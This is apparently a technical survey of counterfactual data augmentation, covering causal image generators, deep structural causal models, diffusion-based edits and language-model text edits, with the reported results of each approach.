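*M* := shape(*Y₁*, *U₁*)

*F* := texture(*Y₂*, *U₂*)

*B* := background(*Y₃*, *U₃*)

*X* := compose(*M*, *F*, *B*)

Each *Y* is a class label, such as "ostrich", and each *U* is random noise that varies the result within the class. *M* is a mask with a value for every pixel, from 0 for background to 1 for the object. *F* is an image filled with the object's texture, and *B* is a scene with no object in it.

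The last step, the composer, is a fixed formula with nothing to learn. For each pixel it computes

*x* = *m* × *f* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Suppose a pixel at the edge of an ostrich has a mask value of 0.9, a texture brightness of 200 and a background brightness of 50. The result is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. Changing the background brightness to 150 raises the result to 195. For a pixel well inside the bird, where *m* is 1, the same change has no effect.

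The network has no separate pictures of shapes, textures and backgrounds to learn from, so its training objective has to force the separation. For photographs, each mechanism starts as a copy of BigGAN, an image generator from 2018. During training, all three mechanisms receive the same label and noise as the original BigGAN, and a *reconstruction* penalty measures how far the composed image differs from BigGAN's picture. Each mechanism also has a penalty of its own:

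- *Shape.* U2-Net, a network that finds the most prominent object in an image, converts the mechanism's output into a mask. The penalty discourages values between 0 and 1: a pixel at 0.5 costs 1 bit and a pixel at 0.99 costs about 0.08. It also discourages masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the image.
- *Texture.* The program cuts 36 small patches from the places where the mask is strongest, arranges them in a square grid and penalises the difference between the grid and the mechanism's output. The grid keeps local details such as an eye but destroys the animal's outline.
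- *Background.* U2-Net searches the mechanism's output for a prominent object, and the penalty increases with whatever it finds. As training goes on, the object shrinks and disappears, and the mechanism fills in the scene behind it.

Sauer and Geiger removed these penalties one at a time. Without the texture penalty, the mask spread over about 90% of the image, so the texture mechanism generated nearly all of it. Removing the background penalty shrank the mask to about 10%, leaving most of the image to the background mechanism. Both failed versions scored close to 200 on the Inception score, an automatic measure of how realistic and varied images are, while the complete network scored 130 and BigGAN 203. Selecting a generator by Inception score alone would therefore have favored one that could not separate the factors.

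Training took 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card because BigGAN was already trained to generate images. The network for digits is simpler and uses no pretrained parts. A second texture mechanism generates the background, and a layer that shuffles patches of the image keeps the digit's shape out of the texture.

### Training classifiers on mixed labels

Once the network is trained, each mechanism gets its own random label. One published image combines the shape of a triumphal arch, the texture of an Indian elephant and the background of a viaduct. Across many such images, the shape label is unrelated to the texture and background labels, as in the balanced set of cows and camels.

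A classifier can then learn any one factor. For digits, it learns to predict the label given to the shape mechanism, and colour doesn't help it do so. For photographs, Sauer and Geiger used a single network with three output layers, or "heads", that share all earlier layers. Each head learns to predict one mechanism's label on generated images, and the network averages the three heads' outputs on real photographs. Each training batch contains 256 real and 256 generated images.

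Averaging makes sense for photographs because attributes other than shape can also be causal. A zebra differs from a horse mainly in its stripes, so a classifier that ignored texture would confuse the two.

Sauer and Geiger got better results when they held the noise fixed and drew several labels for it than when they drew new noise for every image. They suggest that several versions of one image provide a more stable signal. However, these are counterfactual versions of generated images. To alter a real photograph this way, the network would first have to infer the noise that could have produced it. Poinsot, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models*, class the CGN among the methods that could do this only by generating images and discarding those that do not match. They note that the CGN's published code does not include this procedure.

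### Results on coloured digits

The digit experiments use three versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training set of coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour. Double-coloured MNIST adds a background colour for each digit, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped and veined textures. In the test sets, colours and textures are random. Guessing gives 10% accuracy.

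The table includes two competing methods. Learning Not to Learn trains a network to discard information about an attribute specified in advance, in this case colour. Invariant risk minimisation needs data from several environments and looks for attributes whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. The environments here differ in how strongly the colours or textures correlate with the digits, from 90% to 100%.

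| Training method | Coloured MNIST | Double-coloured MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Originals and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 2 environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 5 environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
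| Originals and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Adding images from an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN), the same family of generator as BigGAN, made almost no difference on Wildlife MNIST, so the improvement came from the new combinations rather than from a larger training set. But with 50,000 real digits, adding fewer than about 10,000 counterfactual ones hardly helped.

Sauer and Geiger specified in advance that shape determines the label, while invariant risk minimisation has to infer this from the environments. In another experiment, on double-coloured MNIST, they did not specify the causal factor. They trained one classifier on each factor and compared its accuracy in environments where the colours matched the digit 90%, 95% and 100% of the time. The shape classifier stayed at about 85% throughout, while the background classifier rose from 82.5% to 90.2% and the object-colour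 classifier from 58.7% to 65.1%. Only shape had a stable relationship with the label, so the procedure correctly identified it as the causal factor. Like invariant risk minimisation, this procedure requires several environments, but the mechanisms provide a short list of candidate factors to test.

### Results on ImageNet

The effect was much smaller on photographs. Sauer and Geiger trained a network with separate shape and texture heads on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. An ordinary network followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. The shape head followed it in 54.8% of cases and the texture head in 16.7%, so the heads specialised. The network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

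The background experiments used ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes on which Chang and colleagues tested pasted backgrounds. One test places each object on a different background from its own class, and the other uses a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two tests, called the background gap, measures how much a classifier relies on the background.

| Training data | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Gap |
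|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |
| Photographs with random backgrounds | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 points |

The gap shrank by 4 points, but 2.8 of them came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. A classifier that stops using the background should lose some accuracy where the background used to help. Someone who needs correct answers in unfamiliar surroundings still gains 1.2 points, but loses 1.4 points on the original photographs. The gap alone is a poor measure of a classifier. The one in the last row has the smallest gap but is also the least accurate, possibly because it had fewer training images.

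Sauer and Geiger assume that the causal structure is known and that each image has one main object that stands apart from its background. This excludes crowded scenes and many medical images. The images they generate also look less realistic than BigGAN's. The texture of a small bird may still contain sky, and traces of a large object can remain in the background. They conclude that the generated images can change what a classifier relies on but are not good enough to make it more accurate on ImageNet.

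### A causal graph for labelled variables

An X-ray has no obvious object and background, but it usually comes with a record of the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. A causal graph can connect these variables to each other and to the image. CausalGAN, an early example from 2018, uses one network to produce labels such as "young" and "moustache" and a second to generate a matching face. Sauer and Geiger note that it can generate women with moustaches although its training data contained no such faces. But it has no practical way to infer the noise that would generate a given photograph, so it cannot edit the face in it.

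A small example with invented numbers shows what this inference adds. Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Suppose that a patient's lung volume in litres is

volume := 6 − 0.02 × age − 1.0 × effusion + *u*

where *effusion* is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for others, and the noise *u* covers everything else, such as the patient's build. A patient of 60 has an effusion and a lung volume of 4.1 litres. What would the volume have been without the effusion?

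1. *Abduction.* The formula without noise gives 6 − 1.2 − 1.0 = 3.8 litres. The patient has 4.1, so *u* is 0.3.
2. *Action.* Set *effusion* to 0.
3. *Prediction.* With the same *u*, the volume is 6 − 1.2 − 0 + 0.3 = 5.1 litres.

An image generator can now draw this patient's X-ray with no effusion and a volume of 5.1.

An edit that removes only the fluid would leave the volume at 4.1. In a patient of 60 with no effusion, that volume implies a *u* of −0.7, meaning lungs that are naturally much smaller than this patient's. Many such edits would fill the training set with compressed lungs labelled "no effusion". The classifier would learn to ignore small lungs, even though they are a real effect of the disease in this example.

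### Deep structural causal models

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) replaced hand-written formulas like this one with neural networks. People still supply the graph, but the networks learn each assignment from data.

Abduction requires running an assignment backwards. For single numbers such as age or volume, the researchers used normalising flows, which are networks built from reversible steps, so they can recover the noise exactly. Reversible networks are expensive for images. The researchers instead used a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses the image into a short code *z* and a decoder predicts every pixel from the code and the image's parents in the causal graph. The counterfactual image is

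*x̃* = *x* + *μ*(*z*; new parents) − *μ*(*z*; old parents)

where *μ* is the decoder's prediction. Say a pixel has a brightness of 120 and the decoder predicts 110 for the old parents and 140 for the new ones. The new pixel is 120 + 140 − 110 = 150. The decoder could not account for 10 units of the original brightness, and the formula carries them over. This preserves fine detail that the decoder alone would blur.

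To test the method against correct answers, Pawlowski and colleagues altered MNIST so that thicker digits were brighter. Apart from noise, a digit with a stroke thickness of 1.5 had a brightness of about 87, and one with a thickness of 3.5 had a brightness of about 232. They then asked three models to make digits thicker by 2 and measured the average error per pixel:

- A model with no links from thickness or brightness to the image left the image unchanged, with an error of 41.6.
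- A model with links to the image, but none from thickness to brightness, made the digit thicker and left its brightness the same. Its error was 31.8. This is the same mistake as leaving the lung volume at 4.1.
- A model with the full graph had an error of 17.6.

An ordinary measure of fit would not have identified the best of the three models. The second model reconstructed images slightly more accurately than the full one and had a higher bound on the likelihood of the data as a whole (−5,527 against −5,693, where higher is better). Its missing arrow became obvious only under intervention.

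They also modelled brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using age, sex, total brain volume and the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain) as variables. Making a patient older in the model enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, while the folds that distinguish one person's brain from another's stayed in place. Nobody can compare these images with the truth, because a patient has only one actual history. The researchers suggest that a scan of the same person some years later would be an approximate check on the effect of age, provided that the graph is right.

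### Sharper scans and ignored requests

The first deep SCMs worked well only on small images. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) replaced the single code with a hierarchy of codes, from coarse to fine, and produced sharp brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. When they changed which digit an MNIST image showed, a separate classifier recognised the new digit 99.5% of the time. The earlier design scored 83.2% at the same setting and 97.9% at its best.

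Their graph for chest X-rays includes age, sex, race and pleural effusion. They assume that age can cause an effusion, so changing a patient's age to 80 in the model may change the diagnosis as well as the image.

The generator sometimes failed to make the requested change. This can happen because the code already contains most of what the decoder needs, including signs of the patient's real age and disease, so the decoder may rely on the code when it conflicts with the requested value. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore trained a predictor for each parent variable and fine-tuned the generator until the predictor could recover the requested value from the new image. They constrained the fine-tuning so that the generator fit real scans at least as well as before.

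Fine-tuning raised the AUC for detecting a requested change in effusion from 0.72 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. After a requested change of age, the average error in apparent age fell from 10.1 to 6.6 years. But the same predictors guided the fine-tuning and produced these scores, so part of the gain may come from patterns that change a predictor's output but don't look like disease or age to a radiologist. Training on images with such patterns could introduce a new shortcut of the kind that augmentation is meant to remove.

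Researchers commonly test such generators for *composition* (an image comes back unchanged when no change is requested), *effectiveness* (the requested change appears) and *reversibility* (undoing the change restores the original). A generator can do well on some of these tests by failing another. In a comparison on MNIST, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* reports that an earlier model, DiffSCM, preserved images very well but showed the requested digit only 17% of the time, because it barely changed them.

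### Counterfactuals that the data cannot settle

Even a correct graph and unlimited data may not determine what would have happened to one patient. If *u* in the lung formula is spread evenly around zero, a rival model could add *u* for patients with an effusion, subtract it for patients without one, and still predict the same range of volumes for every group of patients. No patient is ever in both states at once, so we cannot determine from ordinary data which model is right. For the 60-year-old patient, the original model gives 5.1 litres without the effusion, while the rival gives 6 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 4.5.

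A further assumption is needed to rule out the rival, for example that a higher *u* always means a larger volume. Poinsot and colleagues sorted published methods by the guarantees they offer. Methods whose assignments are unrestricted neural networks have no guarantee of this kind, while those in which each noise value matches exactly one outcome have one for three common causal structures, under additional conditions. Generators that must also learn their factors without labels are even less constrained.

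This is probably a smaller problem for augmentation than for medical advice. The two lung models give different volumes for individual patients but produce the same mix of volumes across the dataset, and a classifier trained on single labelled images learns from the mix. The difference matters more if training compares each image with its edited version.

Hidden common causes are a more serious concern, because they distort the mix as well. Suppose smoking makes effusions more likely and reduces lung volume, but the hospital did not record who smokes. The model would attribute part of smoking's effect to the effusion, and every edit that removed an effusion would enlarge the lungs too much. Pawlowski and colleagues and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues both assume there are no hidden common causes. Poinsot and colleagues found only five methods that allow for them. One, the CGN, does so only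 for its fixed structure, and the other four require knowledge of where in the graph the hidden causes act.

Neither of the two papers on deep SCMs tests whether the images improve a classifier. Pawlowski and colleagues list data augmentation as a possible application, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues leave it to future work. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) later used the hierarchical model to make images for contrastive training, in which a network learns to represent two versions of the same image similarly. For simplicity, it assumed that the image's parents do not affect each other. Under that assumption, the graph only lists the variables that can be edited, and editing one never changes another, unlike in the lung example. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues directly compared causal with non-causal conditioning, using a version of the hierarchical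 model that can also predict missing variables from the image, which eases the original method's need for a complete record for every patient.

### Steering a pretrained generator

Building and training a causal model may be unnecessary if an existing generator already separates some of the factors. Researchers had found that shifting BigGAN's internal values in certain directions changes the camera angle or the background, with similar effects across many classes. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) used these shifts to imitate interventions.

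They first identified the 60 directions in which BigGAN's internal values vary most. To make a training image, they chose a class, generated an example, and moved its internal values a random distance along one of the directions. The directions and distances come from the same distribution for every class, so the change is unrelated to the label. Real photographs are harder to change this way because BigGAN cannot reproduce most of them accurately. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which redraws one image in the visual style of another, to carry some of the variation in the generated images over to the photographs.

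Although Kaddour and colleagues count this method as hand-crafted, the directions in the ImageNet experiments were chosen largely automatically. This saves work, but it also means that nobody confirmed that each of the 60 directions preserves the object's identity. If one of them turned a ladle into a spoon, the image would still be labeled as a ladle.

The main test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects deliberately taken against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-152, a large image classifier of the time, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The second column gives its accuracy when random rotations and colour changes are also applied to the training images.

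| Training data | Standard training | With rotations and colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 30.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet and ordinary BigGAN images | 33.2% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet and steered BigGAN images | 34.5% | 39.2% |
| The same, with style transfer to real photographs | 34.7% | 39.4% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise the improvement from the published 30.0% to 39.4%. Most of that gain came from rotations and colour changes, which take one line of code to add. When both training sets included these changes, the steered images and style transfer added 2.0 points. They added 3.0 points compared with unsteered images from the same generator, which is a fairer measure of the interventions because both networks had the same extra rounds of training. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose, from 78.6% to 79.6%, whereas the CGN's images reduced it. Steered images probably look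 more natural than the CGN's because BigGAN generates each one whole instead of assembling it from a mask and two layers.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. It gives upper and lower bounds on the causal effect of an image *x* on its label. The bounds are 1 − *P*(*x* | *z*) apart, so they get closer when the chosen intervention *z* makes *x* more probable. But any particular photograph is extremely improbable, so the bounds still cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The researchers did find that settings with a higher *P*(*x* | *z*) produced more accurate classifiers, so *P*(*x* | *z*) is useful for choosing the strength of an intervention.

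### Diffusion-based causal models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They have largely replaced older generators, and since 2025 researchers have used them to build more flexible causal models. The user still has to supply a graph and labelled variables.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* uses a diffusion model with deterministic steps, which can therefore run in reverse. Given a photograph and its actual attributes, the program runs the steps backwards to find the noise that would have produced the photograph, then runs them forwards from that noise with the new attributes. The method can handle several parent variables, including continuous ones such as stroke thickness, whereas the earlier DiffSCM could handle only one, with a fixed set of values.

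The recovered noise preserves a picture's layout better than it preserves a person's identity. The researchers therefore added *semantic abduction*, in which an encoder produces a second code that describes the picture's overall content and stays fixed during generation.

Diffusion models can ignore requests too, and the usual remedy is called guidance. At each step, the model estimates the noise to remove twice, once with the new attributes and once without any, and exaggerates the difference:

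estimate = without + *ω* × (with − without)

When *ω* is 1, this is the estimate with the new attributes. When it is 3, the attributes have three times as much influence. The next table shows the effect of adding or removing glasses in small photographs of faces. The first score rises when the glasses are present or absent as requested, and the second rises with any visible change to the face. The last column gives the error when no change was requested.

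| Method | Guidance | Glasses as requested (F1) | Visible change | Error with no change requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | none | 94.1 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Noise only | *ω* = 3 | 99.3 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| Noise and semantic code | none | 93.3 | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| Noise and semantic code | *ω* = 3 | 97.7 | 0.107 | 0.174 |

Stronger guidance produces the glasses more reliably but changes more of the face. The semantic code reduces this side effect but makes the edit slightly less reliable. Dynamic abduction adjusts the guidance at every step to keep the result closer to the original, and improves backgrounds and hairstyles. In the published examples, the researchers tuned it separately for each photograph, which would be impractical for a training set of a million images.

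On MNIST, the older hierarchical autoencoder reproduced unchanged images far more accurately than any of the diffusion versions, but it changed the digit less reliably (95.3%, against 99.9% for a strongly guided diffusion model). The better choice for augmentation depends on which error does more harm. Failing to make the intended change gives the image a wrong label, while making an unwanted change may create a new correlation.

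The face experiments also produced errors that the graph did not prevent. The graph included variables for smiling, an open mouth and glasses. When the researchers changed whether a person was smiling, some people lost their hair or glasses, because these attributes were correlated with smiling in the training photographs. The researchers fixed this by adding sex, lipstick, baldness and hats to the graph and holding them constant. The model could preserve only attributes that someone had thought to include, which is also the main limitation of hand-crafted edits.

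*Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds a structural causal model of the attributes to a large pretrained text-to-image generator. The causal model carries out abduction, action and prediction on the attributes, and the generator produces the corresponding image. This could combine the image quality of a general-purpose generator with an explicit causal graph.

*Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses a much simpler graph, in which the label causes some features of the image and unnamed factors cause the rest. It steers the image towards another class using a classifier's gradient, which indicates how to alter the pixels to make that class more likely. The noise recovered from the original image is meant to preserve everything else. This removes the need to label each attribute, but it relies on the classifier. If the classifier recognises camels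 by the sand, the easiest way to make it classify a cow as a camel is to change the ground in the image.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses this error. Its generator alters an image until the classifier being trained changes its answer, and a separate "teacher" judges whether the causal attribute really changed. If it did, the program discards the image. If only the sand changed, the program adds the image to the training set with its original label, "cow", and retrains the classifier. The causal knowledge comes from the teacher's judgement of each image, so nobody has to draw a graph in advance.

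## Edits by general-purpose language and image models

A large pretrained model can edit text or images from a description of the change, such as "make this review positive" or "a photo of a cow on a beach", without a causal graph or a person to do the rewriting. Supporters of this approach argue that such models have learned enough about how things in the world relate to each other to change one thing and fill in the rest plausibly. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) add the practical argument that a programmer can write code to rotate or blur a picture but can't write a formula that turns a cartoon into a photograph, while a prompt can describe either change.

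However, the model may not make the requested change, or may change other things as well. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes its machine-written edits as approximations, because exact counterfactuals of text cannot be obtained. The main evidence for these edits is therefore the performance of classifiers trained on them.

### From a retrieved sentence to a training example

Language models tend to repeat the same few edits. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 was given the premise that someone's taxes are a hundred and thirty five, and the hypothesis "My taxes are $135". Asked for a contradiction, it wrote "My taxes are not $135". A training set full of such edits would teach a classifier that "not" means contradiction, a shortcut that many inference datasets already contain. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to get more varied edits with a six-step method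 that gives GPT-3 words from real sentences.

1. *Train a search engine for opposites.* An ordinary search engine returns text that resembles the query. CORE needs text on a similar subject that would have a different label. Two BERT networks convert the query and each candidate into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the lists is the candidate's score. In training, a human-written counterfactual of the query should get a high score *s⁺*, and a paraphrase of the query a low score *s⁻*. With one of each, the loss is −log[exp(*s⁺*)/(exp(*s⁺*) + exp(*s⁻*))]. If the paraphrase scores 2 and the counterfactual 1, the loss is 1.31. With the scores reversed, it is 0.31.
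2. *Retrieve.* The program searches about 8 million sentences for film reviews, or 7 million passages for sentence pairs. For the tax example, it found a sentence about a sister who spent over $2,000 on a computer that she will probably never use.
3. *Extract keywords.* It removes articles, conjunctions and punctuation, and keeps the remaining words as a list.
4. *Edit.* GPT-3 receives the original text, the target label, the word list, a few worked examples, and instructions similar to those that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers. Here it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135".
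5. *Label.* The program gives the new text the target label without checking it.
6. *Train.* The edited examples join the full original training set, and a classifier learns from both. Dixit and colleagues used DeBERTa, a Microsoft relative of BERT.

For sentiment, they edited the same 1,700 film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had revised. Every row in this table after the first adds 1,700 examples to the full IMDb training set.

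| Added to the IMDb training set | IMDb | Tweets | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Yelp | Reviews edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0% | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Unedited Amazon film reviews | 91.2% | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Human edits | 91.3% | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 91.1% | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
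| CORE edits | 91.2% | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% |

CORE gained 6.2 points on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and 2.8 on tweets. It did better than the human edits on all three outside sources. The human edits did better on test reviews that people had also edited, which are probably similar in style. GPT-3 without the retrieved words achieved more than half of CORE's gain on SST-2 and did slightly better than CORE on Yelp, so much of the benefit came from the language model alone.

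These results are surprising, given how many labels were wrong. Dixit and colleagues checked 100 edits for each task and found wrong labels on 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the sentence pairs. At that rate, about 700 of the 1,700 added reviews were mislabeled, but those 700 made up less than 3% of the whole training set. The researchers attribute CORE's success to the variety of its edits. A few words, such as "great" and "bad", were much more strongly associated with one label in the human-edited reviews than in the CORE-edited ones.

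CORE still relies on human work, however, because its search engine for film reviews was trained on the same human edits that CORE is compared with in the table.

The choice of retrieved words mattered more for sentence pairs. The researchers added about 9,500 edited pairs to MNLI, a large inference dataset, and tested on HANS, a set of pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.6% with CORE, but fell to 64.4% with GPT-3 alone and to 60.5% when an ordinary keyword search replaced the trained one. On most other inference tests, CORE changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

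Retrieved sentences may also help human editors. In another experiment, people who saw them made more varied edits to 200 sentence pairs than people who did not. But the first group were computer science graduate students and the second were crowd workers, so the difference may have come from the editors' backgrounds.

### Machine edits against human edits

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also automated the choice of which words to change. It trains a classifier on the original data and measures how strongly each word influences the classifier's prediction. It then masks the most influential words and uses T5, a Google language model, to fill the gaps to fit a different label. For example, given the premise that men are riding bicycles in a line, it changed the entailed sentence "The men riding together" to "The men riding horses", which contradicts the premise.

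T5 often restored the original words regardless of the requested label. Wen and colleagues therefore penalised it for giving those words a high probability when the label had changed, which increased the share of successful label changes from 42% to 69%. They then used the original classifier to discard any edit whose predicted label differed from the requested one.

This is circular, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut may select the shortcut for editing and then accept the result. The researchers reduced the risk by editing only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly. They also repeated Kaushik and colleagues' film-review test on sentence pairs. Masking the selected words hurt accuracy more than masking other words, a pattern Kaushik and colleagues had not seen with automatically chosen words. But the selected words only moderately matched those that people had marked,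 with an F1 score of 0.46 out of 1.

Across six difficult inference tests, AutoCAD raised the average accuracy of a small BERT model from 60.4% to 68.4%, compared with 65.4% for human edits. For the larger and better-trained RoBERTa-large, it raised the average from 75.1% to 78.3%, almost the same as the 78.1% with human edits. AutoCAD could edit any of the 20,000 training pairs, while the human edits covered only a subset. The comparison therefore favours machine editing partly because machine edits are easier to produce in large numbers.

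Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argued that edits don't have to be small. Their program picks out the subjects of a sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and requires a language model to write a new sentence containing them. To reverse a negative review, it uses a version of GPT-2 trained only on positive reviews. The program looks for the sentence *y* that maximises

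*P*(*y* | opening words) − *λ* × (number of missing subjects)

where *λ* is large, so leaving out a subject is costly. The result is a fluent sentence about the same things, but often with a different structure. The subjects are essential to the method: without them, the classifier did worse on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews.

When Howard and colleagues trained on all the edits available from each source, machine edits gave better results than human edits on Yelp (95.0% against 93.9%) and Amazon reviews (92.3% against 92.0%). The next table compares training sets of equal size, using the version of their method that keeps more of the original opening.

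| Edits in the training set | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Reviews edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Human edits | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% | 91.0% | 96.1% |

With equal quantities of each, machine and human edits are tied on Amazon reviews, and the difference on Yelp is smaller than the variation between training runs. Machine edits still lead by a point on SST-2, but the language models that wrote them had trained on that dataset, including its test sentences. Human edits are better on tweets. When the researchers checked 50 of the machine edits, only about half had reversed the sentiment. These results suggest that in 2022 machine edits could roughly match human ones for sentiment at much lower cost, but not that they were better.

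In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) studied harmful language, a harder case. They compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT (then using GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 (an open Google model) and Polyjuice (a version of GPT-2 trained to make specific kinds of edit). They trained RoBERTa classifiers on equal amounts of data to detect sexism and hate speech, then tested them on several datasets from other sources. Human edits produced the best classifiers for hate speech, with ChatGPT's edits a close second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

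Many of the machine edits did not change the correct label. One system turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a sentence in which men are less willing, which is still a stereotype. The researchers read 100 edits from each system for each task and found that ChatGPT failed to change the label in 14% of its edits for sexism and 42% for hate speech. The other two systems failed much more often. Human edits had the clearest advantage on hate speech, where ChatGPT made more mistakes.

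The two tasks also differed in who wrote the human edits (experts for hate speech, crowd workers for sexism). The sexism edits only had to make sexist text harmless, but the hate speech edits also had to make harmless text hateful, which ChatGPT sometimes refused to do.

Sen and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Howard and colleagues. Replacing a few opinion words often reverses the sentiment of a film review, but removing a stereotype requires recognising what makes the sentence offensive. People had also checked the human edits in this comparison and removed invalid ones, while the machine edits went into training unchecked. The comparison therefore measures the value of checking as well as human writing.

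### Who labels an edited text

The easiest way to label an edited text is to assume a label. When an edit is meant to preserve the label, a program copies the original one, which is wrong if the edit has changed the meaning. For example, if an edit inserts "supposed to be" before "great" and the program still labels the review positive, the classifier learns to ignore the phrase that made the review negative.

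A second option is to label the edits with the classifier being trained. But the data is being augmented because this classifier makes mistakes, so it will mislabel many of the examples that could have corrected them.

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, trained a separate classifier to predict an edited text's label from the original text, the original label and the edited text. This is easier than predicting the label from the edited text alone, because this classifier only has to learn which kinds of change reverse an opinion. The fuller version also uses the main classifier's predictions for both texts, so it can learn where those predictions are wrong.

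The researchers started with 4,000 labelled film review sentences and 1,000 edits by Polyjuice. People labelled 100 of the edits, and the pairwise labeller did the other 900. In the best version, the program also generated new edits in areas where the labeller was uncertain, which makes each human label more informative. The table shows error rates on reviews and tweets from other sources.

| Source of labels for the edits | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
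|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits used | 9.2% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 15.2% |
| Assumed unchanged, except after negation | 11.3% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 15.4% |
| The main classifier | 9.3% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 15.5% |
| Pairwise labeller | 8.0% | 14.3% | 18.1% | 14.2% |
| Pairwise labeller with predictions and selected edits | 7.2% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 11.9% |

Assuming that the edits left labels unchanged gave worse results than not using the edits, and labeling the edited texts with the main classifier did not help either. The best version reduced the error rate on Amazon reviews by about a third, bringing it close to the 11.7% of a classifier trained on Amazon data.

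The labeller could handle kinds of edit it had not seen in training. When Balashankar and colleagues removed all negations from the labeller's training data, the main classifier's error rate on negated sentences rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. When they also removed negations from the main classifier's augmented data, the error rate rose to 11.2%. A good labeller therefore cannot make up for a generator that never produces a particular kind of edit.

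Human edits probably have a smaller advantage now than in the comparison by Sen and colleagues, which used the ChatGPT of 2023. Wrong labels were a major reason for ChatGPT's weaker results, and current models follow editing instructions far more reliably. In the *UNMASK* audit, for example, nearly all the machine-written edits kept the correct label, although keeping a label is usually easier than reversing one. The human advantage may have disappeared for simple tasks such as sentiment. The change is less certain for hate speech, because a model that refuses to write hateful text cannot supply the half of the edits that require it. A new comparison would need equal numbers of edits from current models and people, with both sets checked in the same way.

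### Editing pictures from a text prompt

An image edit has to preserve the object as well as change its surroundings. Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open diffusion model that generates images from text:

- *SDEdit* partly covers a picture with noise, then removes the noise while steering the result towards a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant". More noise permits a larger change but preserves less of the original.
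- *ControlNet* extracts the edges in the original picture and makes the new one follow them.
- *InstructPix2Pix* is a version of the model trained on examples of pictures, editing instructions and results.
- *Text-only generation* ignores the original picture and creates a new one from the prompt.

Text-only generation is therefore closer to an intervention than to a counterfactual.

The researchers also tried a simpler alternative called *retrieval*, in which they used the same prompts to search the web images Stable Diffusion was trained on and added the pictures they found.

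In the first set of experiments, a classifier learned from one style or setting and had to recognise the same objects in others. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has everyday objects in four styles, NICO++ has objects in six settings such as grass and water, and DomainNet has six styles, including rough drawings. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The second row shows the best result on each dataset from ten older methods, such as blending pictures, cutting out patches and changing colours.

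| Training data | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 62.0% | 61.9% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Best older augmentation | 68.9% | 63.0% | 70.6% | 26.5% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 66.8% | 62.3% | 70.3% | 27.7% |
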